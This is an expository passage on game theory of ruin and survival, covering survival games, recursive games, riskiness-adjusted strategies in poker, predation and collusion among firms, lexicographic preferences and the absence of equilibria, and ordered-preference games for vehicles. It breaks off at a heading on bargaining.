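Milnor and Shapley proved that if the matrix has no zeros, the contest has a value that does not depend on Q, the worth of a stalemate, because each player has an optimal strategy that forces play to end. In the proof, Player 1 chooses its moves so that its chance of winning, v(r), never falls on average from one round to the next, whatever Player 2 does. Since v(r) is bounded, a standard theorem shows that it must approach a limit. If v increases with r, Player 1's fortune must approach a limit too. But it can't do so while at least some minimum amount changes hands in every round, so someone must run out of money. Extra arguments cover the case where v has flat stretches.

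In *Game of survival*, Domanskii uses the name "game of survival for player I" only for the case Q = 1, where Player 1 wins any contest that never ends. Player 2 can then win only by ruining Player 1, who needs only to survive.

### Everett's recursive games

When all payments are in whole coins, the money can be divided in only finitely many ways, and the contest is a *recursive game*, a type of game Hugh Everett introduced in 1957. A recursive game is a collection of ordinary zero-sum games, called game elements. Each outcome of an element either ends play with a payoff or sends the players to another element. A survival contest over 10 coins has nine elements, one for each division that leaves both players with at least one coin. Milnor and Shapley needed a separate proof for the general case because payments such as 1 and √2 can produce infinitely many divisions.

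Everett proved that every element has a *critical value*, and that each player can get as close to that value as they like by using a fixed plan for each element. Players cannot always reach the value exactly. Suppose each player has one coin. Player 1 attacks or waits, and Player 2 hides or comes out. Attacking wins if Player 2 hides and loses if Player 2 comes out. Waiting wins if Player 2 comes out, and nothing happens if Player 2 hides. If Player 1 attacks with probability 1% in each round, it wins at least 99% of the time, and at 0.1% it wins at least 99.9%. If Player 1 never attacks, Player 2 can hide forever, so Player 1 must accept some risk of ruin to get close to certain victory.

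One can compute the values by starting with two guesses, one that gives Player 1 no chance of winning from any division and one that makes it certain to win. Each time the equation for v is applied to both guesses, they move closer together. After n steps, the lower guess is Player 1's value if a contest still unfinished after n rounds counts as a loss, and the upper guess is its value if such a contest counts as a win. The two guesses converge if play is sure to end.

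This method gives a separate strategy for every division of the money, and each player has to know how much the other holds. A much simpler plan is to play each round as if it were the only one, maximising the expected number of coins won.

### Winning coins and losing the contest

*Repeated zero-sum games with budget* (Sørensen, 2012) shows that trying to win the most coins in each round can fail badly as a way to win the contest. In its example, one coin changes hands each round, and Player 1 can choose to double the stake. A player that cares only about coins won in the round doubles when the round is favourable, but a player that wants to win the contest should double exactly when it is unfavourable.

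Let p be Player 1's chance of winning a round and let α = (1 − p)/p. By the gambler's-ruin formula, its chance of winning the contest is

W₁ = (α^r − 1)/(α^R − 1).

Doubling every stake has the same effect as halving both fortunes, so with doubled stakes the chance is

W₂ = (α^(r/2) − 1)/(α^(R/2) − 1).

Factoring the numerator and denominator of W₁ as differences of squares gives

W₁ = W₂ × (α^(r/2) + 1)/(α^(R/2) + 1).

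Since R is larger than r, the last fraction is less than 1 exactly when α is greater than 1, that is, when p is below one half. The weaker player should therefore raise the stakes to shorten the contest, and the stronger player should keep them low, so either player benefits from controlling the stakes.

Sørensen then built a family of matrices for which the round-by-round approach fails completely. In one member of the family, Player 2 secretly picks a number from 1 to 100. Player 1 can play safe by naming one number, losing a coin if Player 2 picked it and otherwise breaking even. Or it can gamble on a block of 49 numbers, winning a coin if Player 2's number is in the block and losing one if it isn't. Against a Player 2 that picks at random, playing safe loses an average of 0.01 coins a round and gambling loses 0.02. The minimax strategy for a single round is therefore always to play safe.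 But playing safe never wins a coin, so Player 1 can't win the contest by doing it every round. If Player 1 starts with 9 coins and Player 2 has 1, gambling wins the contest 88% of the time. With more numbers to choose from and a larger lead in coins, the probability of winning by gambling can be made as close to 100% as one likes.

This result is only partly a defeat for payoff-maximisers. If play is sure to end, Player 1's expected final holding is R times its chance of winning, so a payoff-maximiser that looks ahead to the end plays exactly like one that wants only to avoid ruin. Sørensen's losing player goes wrong because it values the coins it holds at the end of each round, when they are useful only for winning later rounds. The goals themselves lead to different play when the contest can end in a stalemate, or when a player can take coins out of it, as a firm does when it pays its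 owners.

### A better way to value each round

Sørensen's remedy keeps the convenience of a single strategy for every round but changes how the player values coins.

1. Choose a positive number α and replace every payment a in the matrix with (α^a − 1)/ln α. If α = 1, leave the payments as they are. With α above 1, the player values large wins more than proportionally and so accepts more risk. With α below 1, it becomes more cautious.
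2. Find the α at which the new matrix has a minimax value of zero. The value rises with α, so a computer can find the right number by repeatedly halving an interval that contains it. Sørensen calls this number the *riskiness* of the game.
3. Play the minimax strategy of the new matrix in every round, however much money each side has.

At this α, the quantity (α^r − 1)/(α^R − 1) does not fall on average from one round to the next, whatever Player 2 does. It equals 0 when Player 1 is ruined and 1 when Player 1 has won, so Player 1 can guarantee a chance of winning at least equal to its starting value. If a payment can exceed one coin, the guarantee is slightly lower, because the last payment may be more than the loser has left. If no payment exceeds one coin, the strategy is optimal. In the number-guessing game, α is 51/49, and Player 1's strategy under this method is to gamble.

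Sørensen traced the idea to an index of riskiness that the economists Robert Aumann and Roberto Serrano proposed in 2008. But Milnor and Shapley had already used the same transformation, with α written as e^λ, to estimate the value of a game of survival. They also found that a player can safely do without it when the payments are very small compared with both fortunes, because maximising expected money in each round is then close to optimal. Doing so almost surely wins a favourable game. In a balanced game, Player 1's chance of winning is close to its share of the money, and in an unfavourable game no strategy helps much.

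Sørensen tested the method on Kuhn poker, a game with three cards, an ante of one coin each and a single possible bet of one more coin. The first player loses an average of 1/18 of a coin per hand. Sørensen compared a standard equilibrium for a single hand with the strategies for a riskiness of about 1.062.

| Decision | Single-hand equilibrium | Strategy for the whole contest |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 bluffs with the lowest card | 33.3% | 37.6% |
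| Player 1 calls a bet with the middle card | 66.7% | 64.6% |
| Player 2 bluffs with the lowest card | 33.3% | 29.5% |
| Player 2 calls a bet with the middle card | 33.3% | 37.3% |

Player 1 is the underdog and bluffs more. Player 2 has the advantage, so it bluffs less, and it calls more often against an opponent that bluffs more. These small changes have a large effect over a long contest. Sørensen measured how much an opponent that responds perfectly could exploit each pair of strategies. With more coins in play, the gap in the chance of winning grew to about 20 percentage points for the single-hand strategies and fell below 3 for the adjusted ones. The disadvantage of going first also accumulates. If each player starts with 20 coins, the best chance of winning that Player 1 can guarantee is about 22% to 24%, according to Sørensen's bounds.

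### When maximising each round is nearly right

An earlier result suggests the opposite. In *A Near-Optimal Strategy for a Heads-Up No-Limit Texas Hold'em Poker Tournament*, Miltersen and Sørensen (2007) studied the last stage of a real online tournament format, in which two players compete for 8,000 chips. Before each hand, one player must put in 300 chips and the other 600, and they swap roles after every hand. The full game is too large to solve, so they looked for the best strategy that always either folds or bets everything. They treated the tournament as a recursive game with 318 elements and solved about 20,000 optimisation problems. The resulting strategy's probability of winning is within 1.4 percentage points of what the best unrestricted strategy could achieve.

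They then replaced it with strategies that maximise the expected number of chips won in each hand. Against the best reply, Player 1's chance of winning fell by less than 0.1 percentage points. In theory, the drop is small because the players take turns in the better position, so neither has a lasting advantage, and a player's chance of winning stays within about one percentage point of their share of the chips. When chips and winning chances are almost proportional, maximising one nearly maximises the other. In Sørensen's version of Kuhn poker, by contrast, the same player goes first in every hand and so is always at a disadvantage.

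The tournament result covers only strategies that fold or bet everything, so it doesn't establish how much the difference matters in slower play with smaller bets. Still, it shows that the threat of ruin doesn't always require unusual play. A player loses much by playing for chips rather than survival only if the contest persistently favours one side or offers choices between risks of very different sizes.

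### Two players that both want to survive

Milnor and Shapley's scoring cannot represent a contest between two players who both aim to survive. Each would give a stalemate in which both survive a full score of 1, but the scoring is zero-sum, so if that outcome is worth 1 to Player 1, it is worth 0 to Player 2.

Suppose two such players have 5 coins each and play matching pennies without the option to pass. Player 1 can show heads every time while Player 2 alternates between heads and tails, so one coin passes back and forth forever. The matrix has no zeros, and either player could still force the contest to end, but neither can improve its chance of survival by doing so. The arrangement depends on each player knowing what the other wants, because a player that moves predictably could lose every coin to an opponent that prefers to win.

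Research on ruin moved beyond zero-sum contests soon after Milnor and Shapley's report. *Games of economic survival* (Shubik and Thompson, 1959) applied the idea to economics. A follow-up, *One‐person games of economic survival* (Morrill, 1966), dealt with a single player whose surplus rises or falls by chance, which is close to the problem of a firm that depends on a cash reserve. *Repeated two-player games with ruin* (Rubinstein and Rosenthal, 1984) added ruin to the theory of repeated games, where earlier work had mostly assumed that the same players would meet forever.

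### Driving a rival into bankruptcy

Firms that share a market can both profit from high prices or both lose from a price war, so their contest is not zero-sum. But if a firm can be ruined, its rival may gain from *predation*, which means accepting lower profits for a while to have the market to itself later.

Beviá, Corchón and Yasuda (2015), in *Oligopolistic Equilibrium and Financial Constraints*, modelled two firms that choose how much to produce in each of an unlimited number of periods. A firm that makes a loss in any period goes bankrupt and leaves for good. Both firms maximise their payoffs, and neither can save profits from one period to the next. The stronger firm is the one with the lower cost.

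Suppose the price is 10 minus total output, and producing x units costs the weaker firm x² and the stronger firm 0.2x². If neither firm could go bankrupt, the equilibrium would be the *Cournot outputs*, where each firm's output is the most profitable given the other's. The table compares this equilibrium with four other outcomes.

| Outcome | Weaker firm's output | Stronger firm's output | Weaker firm's profit | Stronger firm's profit |
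|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cournot | 1.63 | 3.49 | 5.3 | 14.6 |
| Predation, for one period | 1.63 | Just over 6.74 | Just below 0 | 1.9 |
| Monopoly after predation | None | 4.17 | None | 20.8 |
| Weaker firm produces no more than is safe | 1.43 | 3.57 | 5.1 | 15.3 |
| Highest joint profit | 0.71 | 3.57 | 3.6 | 17.9 |

From the Cournot outputs, the stronger firm can raise its production to just over 6.74. The price then falls below the weaker firm's average cost but stays above its own. It gives up about 12.7 units of profit in that period and gains 6.2 in every later one. If δ is the weight it gives each period relative to the one before, predation pays when

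(1 − δ) × 1.9 + δ × 20.8 > 14.6,

which holds when δ is above about 0.67. A patient firm will therefore attack, and the Cournot outputs are no longer an equilibrium.

Beviá and colleagues showed that an equilibrium still exists in such cases, but the firms must randomise. In the 2020 version of *Oligopolistic equilibrium and financial constraints*, the stronger firm always produces more than its Cournot output and the weaker firm less. In every period the weaker firm has some chance of going bankrupt, so it almost surely fails eventually. The probability of predation rises as the firms become more patient.

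The argument depends heavily on the assumption that a single loss is fatal. A real firm could survive a brief price war by borrowing or drawing on savings. To justify treating bankruptcy as exit, Beviá and colleagues cite estimates that only 18% of bankrupt firms survive in the United States, 20% in the United Kingdom and 6% in France. Cash reserves would change who has the advantage more than they would change the logic. A firm with plenty of cash could sell below its own cost until a poorer rival ran out, even if the rival were just as efficient.

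### Bankruptcy-free outputs

A pair of outputs is *bankruptcy-free* if neither firm makes a loss and neither can bankrupt the other without also bankrupting itself. In the example, this requires the weaker firm to produce at most 10/7, or about 1.43, and the stronger firm at most 50/7, or about 7.14. At those limits, both firms make zero profit. The Cournot outputs are not bankruptcy-free because the weaker firm produces 1.63. If each firm's cost per unit is constant and one firm's is lower, no pair of outputs that keeps both firms in the market is bankruptcy-free, because the lower-cost firm can always set a price between the two costs.

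A weaker firm that put survival first would never produce more than 1.43. Its rival could not then profit from ruining it and would do best to produce 3.57. The weaker firm would earn 5.1 a period, only 0.2 less than at the Cournot outputs, and would stay in business indefinitely. A weaker firm that maximises profit can't easily keep its output that low. If its rival produces 3.57, its most profitable reply is about 1.61, which is above the safe limit and gives the rival a reason to ruin it. The survival-seeking firm is better protected because its rival knows it will not exceed the limit, so in this market it may earn more over time than a firm that maximises profit.

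### What predation does to collusion

Firms *collude* when they keep output low to raise the price. They usually can't enforce such an agreement in court, so collusion lasts only if each firm fears how the other would respond to cheating. In the standard theory, patient firms can collude easily. By the *folk theorem*, players who are patient enough can sustain any outcome that gives each of them more than its minimax payoff, which is the lowest payoff the others can hold it to. A common threat is to return to the Cournot outputs forever if either firm cheats.

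Bankruptcy weakens that threat, because patient firms would not stay at the Cournot outputs if one of them could ruin the other. It also limits how harshly a firm can punish its rival. If bankruptcy were impossible, either firm could flood the market and hold the other's profit to zero, but here a firm that did so would bankrupt itself. Beviá and colleagues therefore recalculated each firm's minimax payoff using only bankruptcy-free outputs, which in the example gives about 1.0 for the weaker firm and 15.3 for the stronger. When costs per unit rise with output, sufficiently patient firms can sustain any bankruptcy-free outcome that gives both firms more than these amounts.

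The stronger firm's minimum is now above the 14.6 it earned at the Cournot outputs, so some agreements become impossible however patient the firms are. *Folk theorem under bankruptcy* (2024) also reports that patience can rule out collusive outcomes. But an agreement that remains possible may give the two firms a higher joint profit. The highest joint profit in the example is 21.4, of which the weaker firm gets only 3.6. The weaker firm would refuse that share if the alternative were a Cournot profit of 5.3, but it is in a weaker bargaining position when the alternative is a risk of ruin. Bevia, Corchon and Yasuda (2020) similarly found, in *Oligopolistic equilibrium and financial constraints*, that the most profitable collusion brings firms a larger total profit when bankruptcy is possible, because it favours the more efficient firm.

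A third firm can make predation less attractive. Beviá, Corchón and Yasuda, in *Firms not only produce and collude…. They kill each other…*, describe three firms that collude but expect cut-throat competition if only two are left. None of the three wants to eliminate another, because the survivors would earn less. A merger that leaves two firms could therefore set off that competition.

Other models differ on how patience affects collusion. In Wiseman's *When Does Predation Dominate Collusion?*, each firm's financial strength changes randomly over time, and its chance of surviving a price war depends on that strength. If no new firms can enter and the existing ones are patient, then under some conditions every equilibrium begins with a price war that lasts until at most one firm is left. Possible entry may help collusion, presumably because a victor would not keep the market to itself for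 long. *Collusion and Predation Under Cournot Competition*, by Dargaud, Sekeris and Menuet (2023), found that firms may be able to collude at intermediate levels of patience, because the threat of predation makes the punishment for cheating worse. In both models, when firms can be ruined, more patience does not necessarily make cooperation easier, since a patient firm cares more about both future collusion and a future monopoly.

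A rival's high output can have causes other than predation. Povel and Raith (2004) studied a market in which one firm had to borrow to pay for production and the other did not. The borrower produced less than it would have with enough money of its own, while its rival produced more and gained market share. Both firms' prices were higher than if neither had been short of money, whereas predation would have lowered them.

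## Survival first, payoff second

A firm that limits its output to avoid bankruptcy may still want as much profit as that limit allows. Such a firm has a lexicographic preference, with survival first and payoff second. When players rank their goals this way, some simple games have no equilibrium.

### Two numbers instead of one

A payoff-maximiser can score each option with one number. A lexicographic agent needs two, the option's probability of survival, s, and its expected payoff, m. It ranks the pair (s, m) above the pair (s′, m′) if

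s > s′, or s = s′ and m > m′.

If an agent has more than two goals, each option has a longer list of numbers, and the agent chooses between two options by comparing the first numbers that differ in their lists.

Blume, Brandenburger and Dekel (1989), in *An Overview of Lexicographic Choice Under Uncertainty*, credit the economist John Chipman with applying this idea to ruin. In their example, the first utility function is the survival-seeker's, which assigns 0 to ruin and 1 to every other outcome. The second assigns ruin −1 and every other outcome its level of wealth. Chipman also considered people who first maximise their chance of reaching some target wealth. Such people may both buy insurance and gamble, a combination that had puzzled economists.

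Lexicographic preferences satisfy independence but break continuity, also called the *Archimedean axiom*. Continuity requires that if an agent ranks p above q and q above r, some mixture of p and r is exactly as good as q.

Suppose p is 150 units for certain, q is 105 units for certain and r is ruin. A payoff-maximiser with a cost of ruin K is indifferent between q and a gamble that gives p with probability γ and r otherwise when

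150γ − K(1 − γ) = 105, or γ = (105 + K)/(150 + K).

This gives a γ of 90% if K is 300, 98.6% if K is 3,000 and 99.85% if K is 30,000. A lexicographic agent ranks the gamble below the sure 105 whenever γ is less than 100% and above it when γ is exactly 100%, so it is never indifferent between them. Any positive number, added to itself enough times, exceeds any larger number. The axiom is named after this property, which a lexicographic agent's goals lack.

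Giving each gamble a single number cannot represent this ranking if the probability of survival can take any value. Gambles with a 90% chance of survival would need a range of scores, from the poorest gamble to the richest, and those with a 91% chance would need a separate, higher range. Every other probability would also need its own range, and each range would contain a fraction that no other range contains. This is impossible because there are uncountably many probabilities but only countably many fractions.

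Melvin Hausner worked out in 1954 what takes the place of the single number. If an agent can rank all gambles consistently and satisfies independence, there is a list of utility functions whose expected values, compared lexicographically, reproduce all its choices. With n possible outcomes, the list needs at most n − 1 functions. Blume and colleagues outline a geometric proof:

1. Treat each gamble as a point, and draw an arrow from the worse gamble to the better one in every pair that the agent does not rank equally. Because of independence, the directions of these arrows form a convex cone.
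2. Find a flat surface through the tip of the cone that has no arrows on one side of it. The direction at right angles to this surface gives the first utility function.
3. Any arrows that lie within the surface connect gambles that tie on the first function. Repeat the argument inside the surface to find the second function, and so on. Each repetition removes one dimension, and there are only n − 1 to begin with.

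The second utility function is not unique, because adding any multiple of the first to it leaves every choice unchanged. In the example above, ruin could have a second utility of −1,000,000 instead of −1. The second function affects only choices between gambles with the same chance of ruin, where the number assigned to ruin cancels out. A lexicographic agent therefore has no finite penalty for ruin that an observer could discover.

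*Elementary non-Archimedean utility theory* describes another way to represent such preferences, using a number system that includes infinitesimals. The agent's score can then be s + εm, where ε is positive but smaller than every ordinary positive number.

### When every act carries some risk

A common objection to lexicographic preferences is that two real options almost never have exactly the same chance of survival. An agent that strictly put survival first would turn down a million units of payoff to reduce its risk of ruin by one in a billion. Payoff would hardly ever affect its choices, so there would be little point in including it in the model.

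Engineers have faced a version of this problem. In *Approximate solutions to games of ordered preference* (2025), De las Heras Molins, Roy-Almonacid and colleagues give simulated vehicles ranked goals and warn that such vehicles may mostly pursue the goals at the top of the list. They recommend defining those goals so that they leave enough room for the lower ones.

One way to do this is to set a threshold. An agent could treat any risk of ruin up to 0.1% as zero, then choose by payoff among the options within the threshold. But small risks accumulate, and an agent that takes a 0.1% risk 1,000 times has a 63% chance of ruin. The threshold also violates independence, as the capped objective does.

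An agent could instead ignore small differences in risk, such as those of less than one percentage point. Suppose it can choose between a payoff of 10 with a 1% risk of ruin, 20 with a 1.6% risk and 30 with a 2.2% risk. It prefers 20 to 10 and 30 to 20, because the risks in each pair differ by only 0.6 points. But the risks of 10 and 30 differ by 1.2 points, so it prefers 10 to 30, and its preferences form a cycle. Rounding each risk to the nearest whole percentage point removes the cycle, but then the agent treats 1.4% and 1.6% as different and 1.6% and 2.4% as the same.

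The simplest solution is to give ruin a large but finite penalty, K. A one-in-a-million risk of ruin then lowers an option's value by K/1,000,000, so it matters only when the payoffs are nearly equal. For any fixed list of options, a high enough K gives the same ranking as a lexicographic preference. For example, if the options are keeping 100 units, a sure 105, a 96% chance of 120 and a 90% chance of 150, with ruin if a gamble fails, a payoff-maximiser ranks them in the same order as a lexicographic agent when K is more than 380. In general, K is high enough if it exceeds the largest difference in expected payoff divided by the smallest nonzero difference in the risk of ruin.

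A finite K probably describes most agents more realistically, since few would give up everything else for a one-in-a-billion improvement in safety. But an agent with a finite K would risk ruin for a large enough payoff. A finite K also matches the lexicographic ranking only when there is a smallest difference in risk. In a game there may not be one, because the risk can depend on how often an opponent attacks, and that probability can be arbitrarily close to zero.

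### A guard game with no equilibrium

In this invented game, Player 1, a guard, chooses between staying in a shelter (Safe) and going outside (Exposed), while Player 2 simultaneously chooses whether to attack or wait. Player 1 gets 0 in the shelter. Outside, it gets 1 if Player 2 waits and is ruined if Player 2 attacks. Player 2 gets 1 for attacking an exposed guard or waiting while the guard is safe, and 0 otherwise.

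| | Player 2 attacks | Player 2 waits |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Player 1: 0; Player 2: 0 | Player 1: 0; Player 2: 1 |
| Exposed | Player 1: ruin; Player 2: 1 | Player 1: 1; Player 2: 0 |

Let x be the probability that Player 1 is exposed and y the probability that Player 2 attacks. Player 1 survives with probability 1 − xy and has an expected payoff of x(1 − y), not counting any cost of ruin. If Player 1 puts survival first and payoff second, there is no Nash equilibrium, even when both players can randomise:

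1. Suppose y is greater than 0. Any exposure lowers Player 1's chance of survival, so its only best reply is x = 0.
2. If x = 0, Player 2 gets 1 for waiting and 0 for attacking, so it never attacks. This contradicts the assumption that y is greater than 0.
3. Suppose instead that y = 0. Player 1 now survives whatever it does, so payoff decides, and its only best reply is x = 1.
4. If x = 1, Player 2 gets 1 for attacking and 0 for waiting, so it always attacks. This contradicts the assumption that y = 0.

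These cases cover every value of y, so no pair of strategies is stable. This result depends on Player 1's second goal, payoff. If Player 1 cared only about survival, the game would have many equilibria, in which Player 2 never attacks and Player 1 is exposed at most half the time. Payoff matters to Player 1 only when the risk of attack is exactly zero, but that is enough to rule out all of these equilibria.

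Now suppose Player 1 is a payoff-maximiser with a cost of ruin K. Being exposed gives it (1 − y) − Ky on average, and staying safe gives it 0. It is indifferent when

y = 1/(1 + K).

Player 2 gets x on average for attacking and 1 − x for waiting, so it is indifferent when x = 1/2. These two probabilities form the only equilibrium.

| Cost of ruin (K) | Chance that Player 2 attacks | Chance that Player 1 is exposed | Chance of ruin per game |
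|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| 9 | 10% | 50% | 5% |
| 99 | 1% | 50% | 0.5% |
| 999 | 0.1% | 50% | 0.05% |

A greater fear of ruin makes attacks rarer but doesn't change how often Player 1 is exposed. Each player's probabilities have to keep the other player indifferent, so how often Player 2 attacks depends on what Player 1 stands to lose, and how often Player 1 is exposed depends on what Player 2 stands to gain. If attacking reduced Player 2's payoff by an extra 0.2, Player 1 would be exposed 60% of the time, whatever the value of K.

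The result also requires Player 2 to know K, Player 1's loss from ruin. Suppose K is 99, but Player 2 thinks it is 9 and attacks 10% of the time. Player 1 would then lose an average of 9 units by leaving the shelter, so it would do better to stay inside. An observer who sees a guard outside half the time can't conclude that the guard has little fear of ruin. If the guard never leaves the shelter, the observer can't tell whether it cares only about survival or expects too many attacks.

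As K grows, the equilibrium strategies approach a limit in which Player 2 never attacks and Player 1 is exposed half the time. But those strategies are not an equilibrium for a lexicographic Player 1, which would always go outside if Player 2 never attacked. Using a very large K to represent "survival first" therefore gives a precise prediction that the lexicographic version does not support.

A threshold also restores the equilibrium. If Player 1 maximises its payoff while keeping its risk of ruin at or below 1%, Player 2 attacks 2% of the time and Player 1 is again exposed half the time. If infinitesimal probabilities are allowed, Player 2 could attack with probability ε/(1 + ε), the earlier formula with K = 1/ε, but no real player can randomise with infinitesimal odds.

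### What Fishburn proved

Fishburn, in *On the Foundations of Game Theory*, showed that lexicographic preferences can cause difficulties even in zero-sum games with two players and two actions each. Game theorists had believed otherwise for years. The mathematician Robert Thrall had written in the 1950s that such preferences were perfectly satisfactory for game theory, and several well-known authors repeated the claim.

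One of his examples is equivalent to matching pennies with a small change. Player 1 wants the coins to match, but if heads and tails give it the same chance of matching, it prefers to show heads. Player 2 has the opposite preferences. In ordinary matching pennies, both players show heads half the time. But here, if Player 2 does so, Player 1 has the same chance of matching whatever it shows, so it always shows heads. Player 2 then always shows tails, which makes Player 1 switch to tails, and so on. Showing heads half the time still gives each player the best result it can guarantee, but the two strategies do not form an equilibrium.

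In another example, a player has no best guarantee. Each player chooses left or right. Player 1 achieves its first goal if both choose left, its second goal if both choose right, and nothing otherwise. If Player 1 sometimes chooses left, Player 2 has to choose right to deny it any chance of its first goal, so Player 1 achieves its second goal whenever it chooses right. Player 1 therefore does better the less often it chooses left, as with attacking in Everett's example. But if it never chooses left, Player 2 can safely choose left, and Player 1 achieves neither goal.

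Fishburn also proved that some of the standard theory still holds. If a lexicographic zero-sum game has an equilibrium, each player's equilibrium strategy gives that player the best result it can guarantee, and each player does equally well in every equilibrium. He proved only that some of these games have no equilibrium. He nevertheless concluded that game theory without the Archimedean axiom is "rather barren".

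The guard game is not zero-sum, because Player 2 gains as much from waiting while the guard is safe as from ruining it. These theorems therefore don't cover it and it needs its own proof, but the problem has the same cause. Any equilibrium with ranked goals must also be an equilibrium when only the first goals count, since a player who could do better on its first goal would do so. When players randomise in equilibrium, they are usually indifferent between several actions, and a second goal can break that tie.

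The fugitive at the river shows how easily this can happen. When the fugitive and the pursuer care only about whether the fugitive lives, there is only one equilibrium, in which all three bridges give the fugitive about a 60% chance of survival. If the fugitive also prefers the shortest of equally safe routes, and one bridge is closest, it will always take that bridge. The pursuer will then wait there, so there is no longer an equilibrium. The second goal would have made no difference if each player's first goal had left it with a single best action.

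Ranked beliefs do not cause this problem. *Lexicographic probabilities and choice under uncertainty* gives the example of a die that is infinitely more likely to land on a side than on an edge, and on an edge than on a corner. An agent with such beliefs has one utility function and a ranked list of probability distributions. Blume, Brandenburger and Dekel (1991), in *Lexicographic Probabilities and Equilibrium Refinements*, showed that if players in a finite game rank their beliefs this way, their possible equilibrium strategies are exactly the ordinary Nash equilibria, so at least one always exists. Further restrictions on the beliefs can rule out implausible equilibria, such as those in which a player chooses an action that is never better than another and sometimes worse.

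### Computing equilibria with ranked goals

Although there is no general guarantee, engineers have developed ways to find equilibria in particular games with ranked goals. Lee, Peters and Fridovich-Keil (2024), in *You Can't Always Get What You Want*, call these *games of ordered preference*. In one of their examples, an ambulance shares a road with other cars. Its goals, in order of priority, are to reach its destination, obey the speed limit and save effort. The other cars put the speed limit ahead of their destination. All of them must avoid collisions, which is a fixed constraint rather than a ranked goal.

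Each vehicle chooses a trajectory z, which lists its positions, speeds and accelerations over time. If J₁ is the cost it most wants to reduce and J₂ is the next, its problem is to

minimise J₂(z) among the trajectories that minimise J₁(z),

given the trajectories of the other vehicles. The cost for speeding adds up any excess over the limit, so all lawful trajectories tie at zero. This works like a threshold and leaves room for lower goals to matter.

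The algorithm of Lee and colleagues turns these nested problems into a single set of equations and inequalities:

1. Start with the most important goal and replace "z minimises J₁" with the first-order conditions for a minimum. These state, roughly, that no small permitted change in z reduces the cost. Each constraint also gets a multiplier that measures how much the constraint raises the cost, and the multiplier must be zero if the constraint has slack.
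2. Add these conditions as constraints on the problem for the next goal, and repeat until no goals are left.
3. Combine the conditions for all players and solve them together. The requirement that either the slack or the multiplier is zero makes this difficult, so the algorithm first allows their product to be slightly above zero. It then lowers the limit in stages, starting each stage from the previous solution.

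Lee and colleagues tested the method on 100 difficult starting positions for an ambulance and two cars, and it converged in 94. In the other six, the three vehicles were almost in a straight line. The researchers suspect that these positions lie on the boundary between different ways of passing, so an equilibrium may still exist for them.

They compared their results with those of vehicles that minimise a weighted sum of costs, with weights of 1, w and w² from the least to the most important goal. When w was 1, the ambulance's cost on its most important goal was 0.168 higher on average than with ranked goals. The difference fell to 0.043 when w was 30, but was 0.046 when w was 50, with a large spread around both averages. In theory, a large enough weight should make the two methods give similar results, but very unequal weights made the equations numerically unstable, which is a drawback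 of using a large finite cost in place of a strict priority.

The method also finds only local equilibria, in which no player can gain by slightly changing its plan. A driver might still do better with a completely different route. Traffic may be an easier case than the guard game, since all the drivers want to avoid a collision, while the guard and the attacker want to outguess each other.

Solving for all players at once is slow, so the method developed by de las Heras Molins and colleagues has the players take turns. Each vehicle treats the others' plans as fixed and does as well as it can on its most important goal. It then does the same for the next goal without doing worse on the first, and so on down the list. The vehicles plan only a short way ahead and start from their previous plans. In tests with an ambulance and two cars, one round took 0.36 seconds with two goals per vehicle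 and 0.32 seconds with three, compared with 45 and 2,676 seconds for an adapted version of the 2024 method.

The plans changed little after the first few rounds, but in some cases they did not settle completely within the 1,000-round limit. The researchers measured accuracy by how much the plans would change in one more round. A small change shows that the plans are stable, but not that they are the best available. In the guard game, players who took turns in this way would cycle forever through Safe, Wait, Exposed and Attack.

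*Breaking Exponential Complexity in Games of Ordered Preference* (Lee, Li and colleagues, 2026) keeps the simultaneous approach but makes the system of equations much smaller. In the 2024 method, the multipliers from each goal become new unknowns in the problem for the next, so the number of unknowns more than doubles with every added goal. The new method leaves out most of the conditions on those multipliers, and the number of unknowns grows only with the square of the number of goals. The table shows results for random games with four players and quadratic costs.

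| Goals per player | Unknowns, 2024 method | Unknowns, 2026 method | Average time, 2024 method | Average time, 2026 method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 136 | 128 | 0.07 s | 0.05 s |
| 4 | 672 | 408 | 2.32 s | 0.32 s |
| 5 | 1,472 | 620 | Failed | 0.60 s |
| 6 | 3,200 | 880 | Failed | 1.19 s |

Lee and colleagues proved that, under some technical conditions, the two sets of equations have the same solutions when costs are quadratic and constraints are linear. In other games, every local equilibrium still solves the smaller set, but some solutions may not be local equilibria. The two methods gave nearly identical answers in 100 random games of this more general kind. The researchers also derived a test that can confirm a solution is a local equilibrium, but acknowledge that it is hard to apply.

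### Goals that must be met forever

In *Equilibria for games with combined qualitative and quantitative objectives* (2021), computer scientist Julian Gutierrez and colleagues studied games that never end, in which each player has two ranked goals. The first is a goal the player either meets or fails, such as always avoiding a crash. The second is to minimise the player's average cost per step.

Even this can leave an agent with no best plan if its memory is limited. Suppose a robot must keep returning to a repair bay forever, but no visit has a deadline. It earns 1 unit for each step it works and nothing for a step in the bay. If it returns every 10 steps, it averages 0.9 a step, and if it returns every 1,000 steps, it averages 0.999. A longer fixed interval always earns more, but a robot that never returns fails its first goal. The robot can reach an average of exactly 1 by doubling the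 interval after each visit, but then it has to count to ever larger numbers, which requires unlimited memory.

Gutierrez and colleagues therefore focused on players with finite memory and on an approximate form of equilibrium. They proved that a computer can always determine whether such a game has an equilibrium of this form, though the time this takes can grow extremely fast with the size of the problem.

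### Harming a rival as the second goal

A player's second goal may also concern its opponent. Krishnendu Chatterjee, Thomas Henzinger and Marcin Jurdziński introduced *secure equilibria* in *Games with secure equilibria* (2004). Each player first maximises its own payoff and then, among options that give it the same payoff, minimises its opponent's payoff. A Nash equilibrium is secure if it is also an equilibrium under these ranked goals.

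Suppose two towns each control the other's water supply, and a town survives only if the other leaves its water on. Cutting off the other's water does not directly harm the town that does it. If the towns choose once, at the same time, and care only about their own survival, any pair of choices is a Nash equilibrium, because neither town's choice affects its own fate. If each also wants to harm the other, both cut off the water and neither survives. But if each town has time to retaliate before its own water runs out, both can survive in a secure equilibrium. Each leaves the water on because the other would retaliate and ruin it.

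Chatterjee and colleagues studied games in which players take turns, see every move and either achieve their own goal or fail. They proved that these games always have a secure equilibrium, and that one of them gives both players at least as much as any other. This does not conflict with Fishburn's results, because players who can see each other's moves don't need to randomise. The guard game also has an equilibrium if Player 2 can see where the guard is before deciding. Player 2 would attack if the guard were exposed, so the guard stays in the shelter and Player 2 waits.

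## Bargaining and war when one side must keep a minimum

Opponents who could ruin each other often negotiate instead. The smallest share each side would accept rather than risk a breakdown depends on what a breakdown would do to that side.

### Nash's bargaining solution

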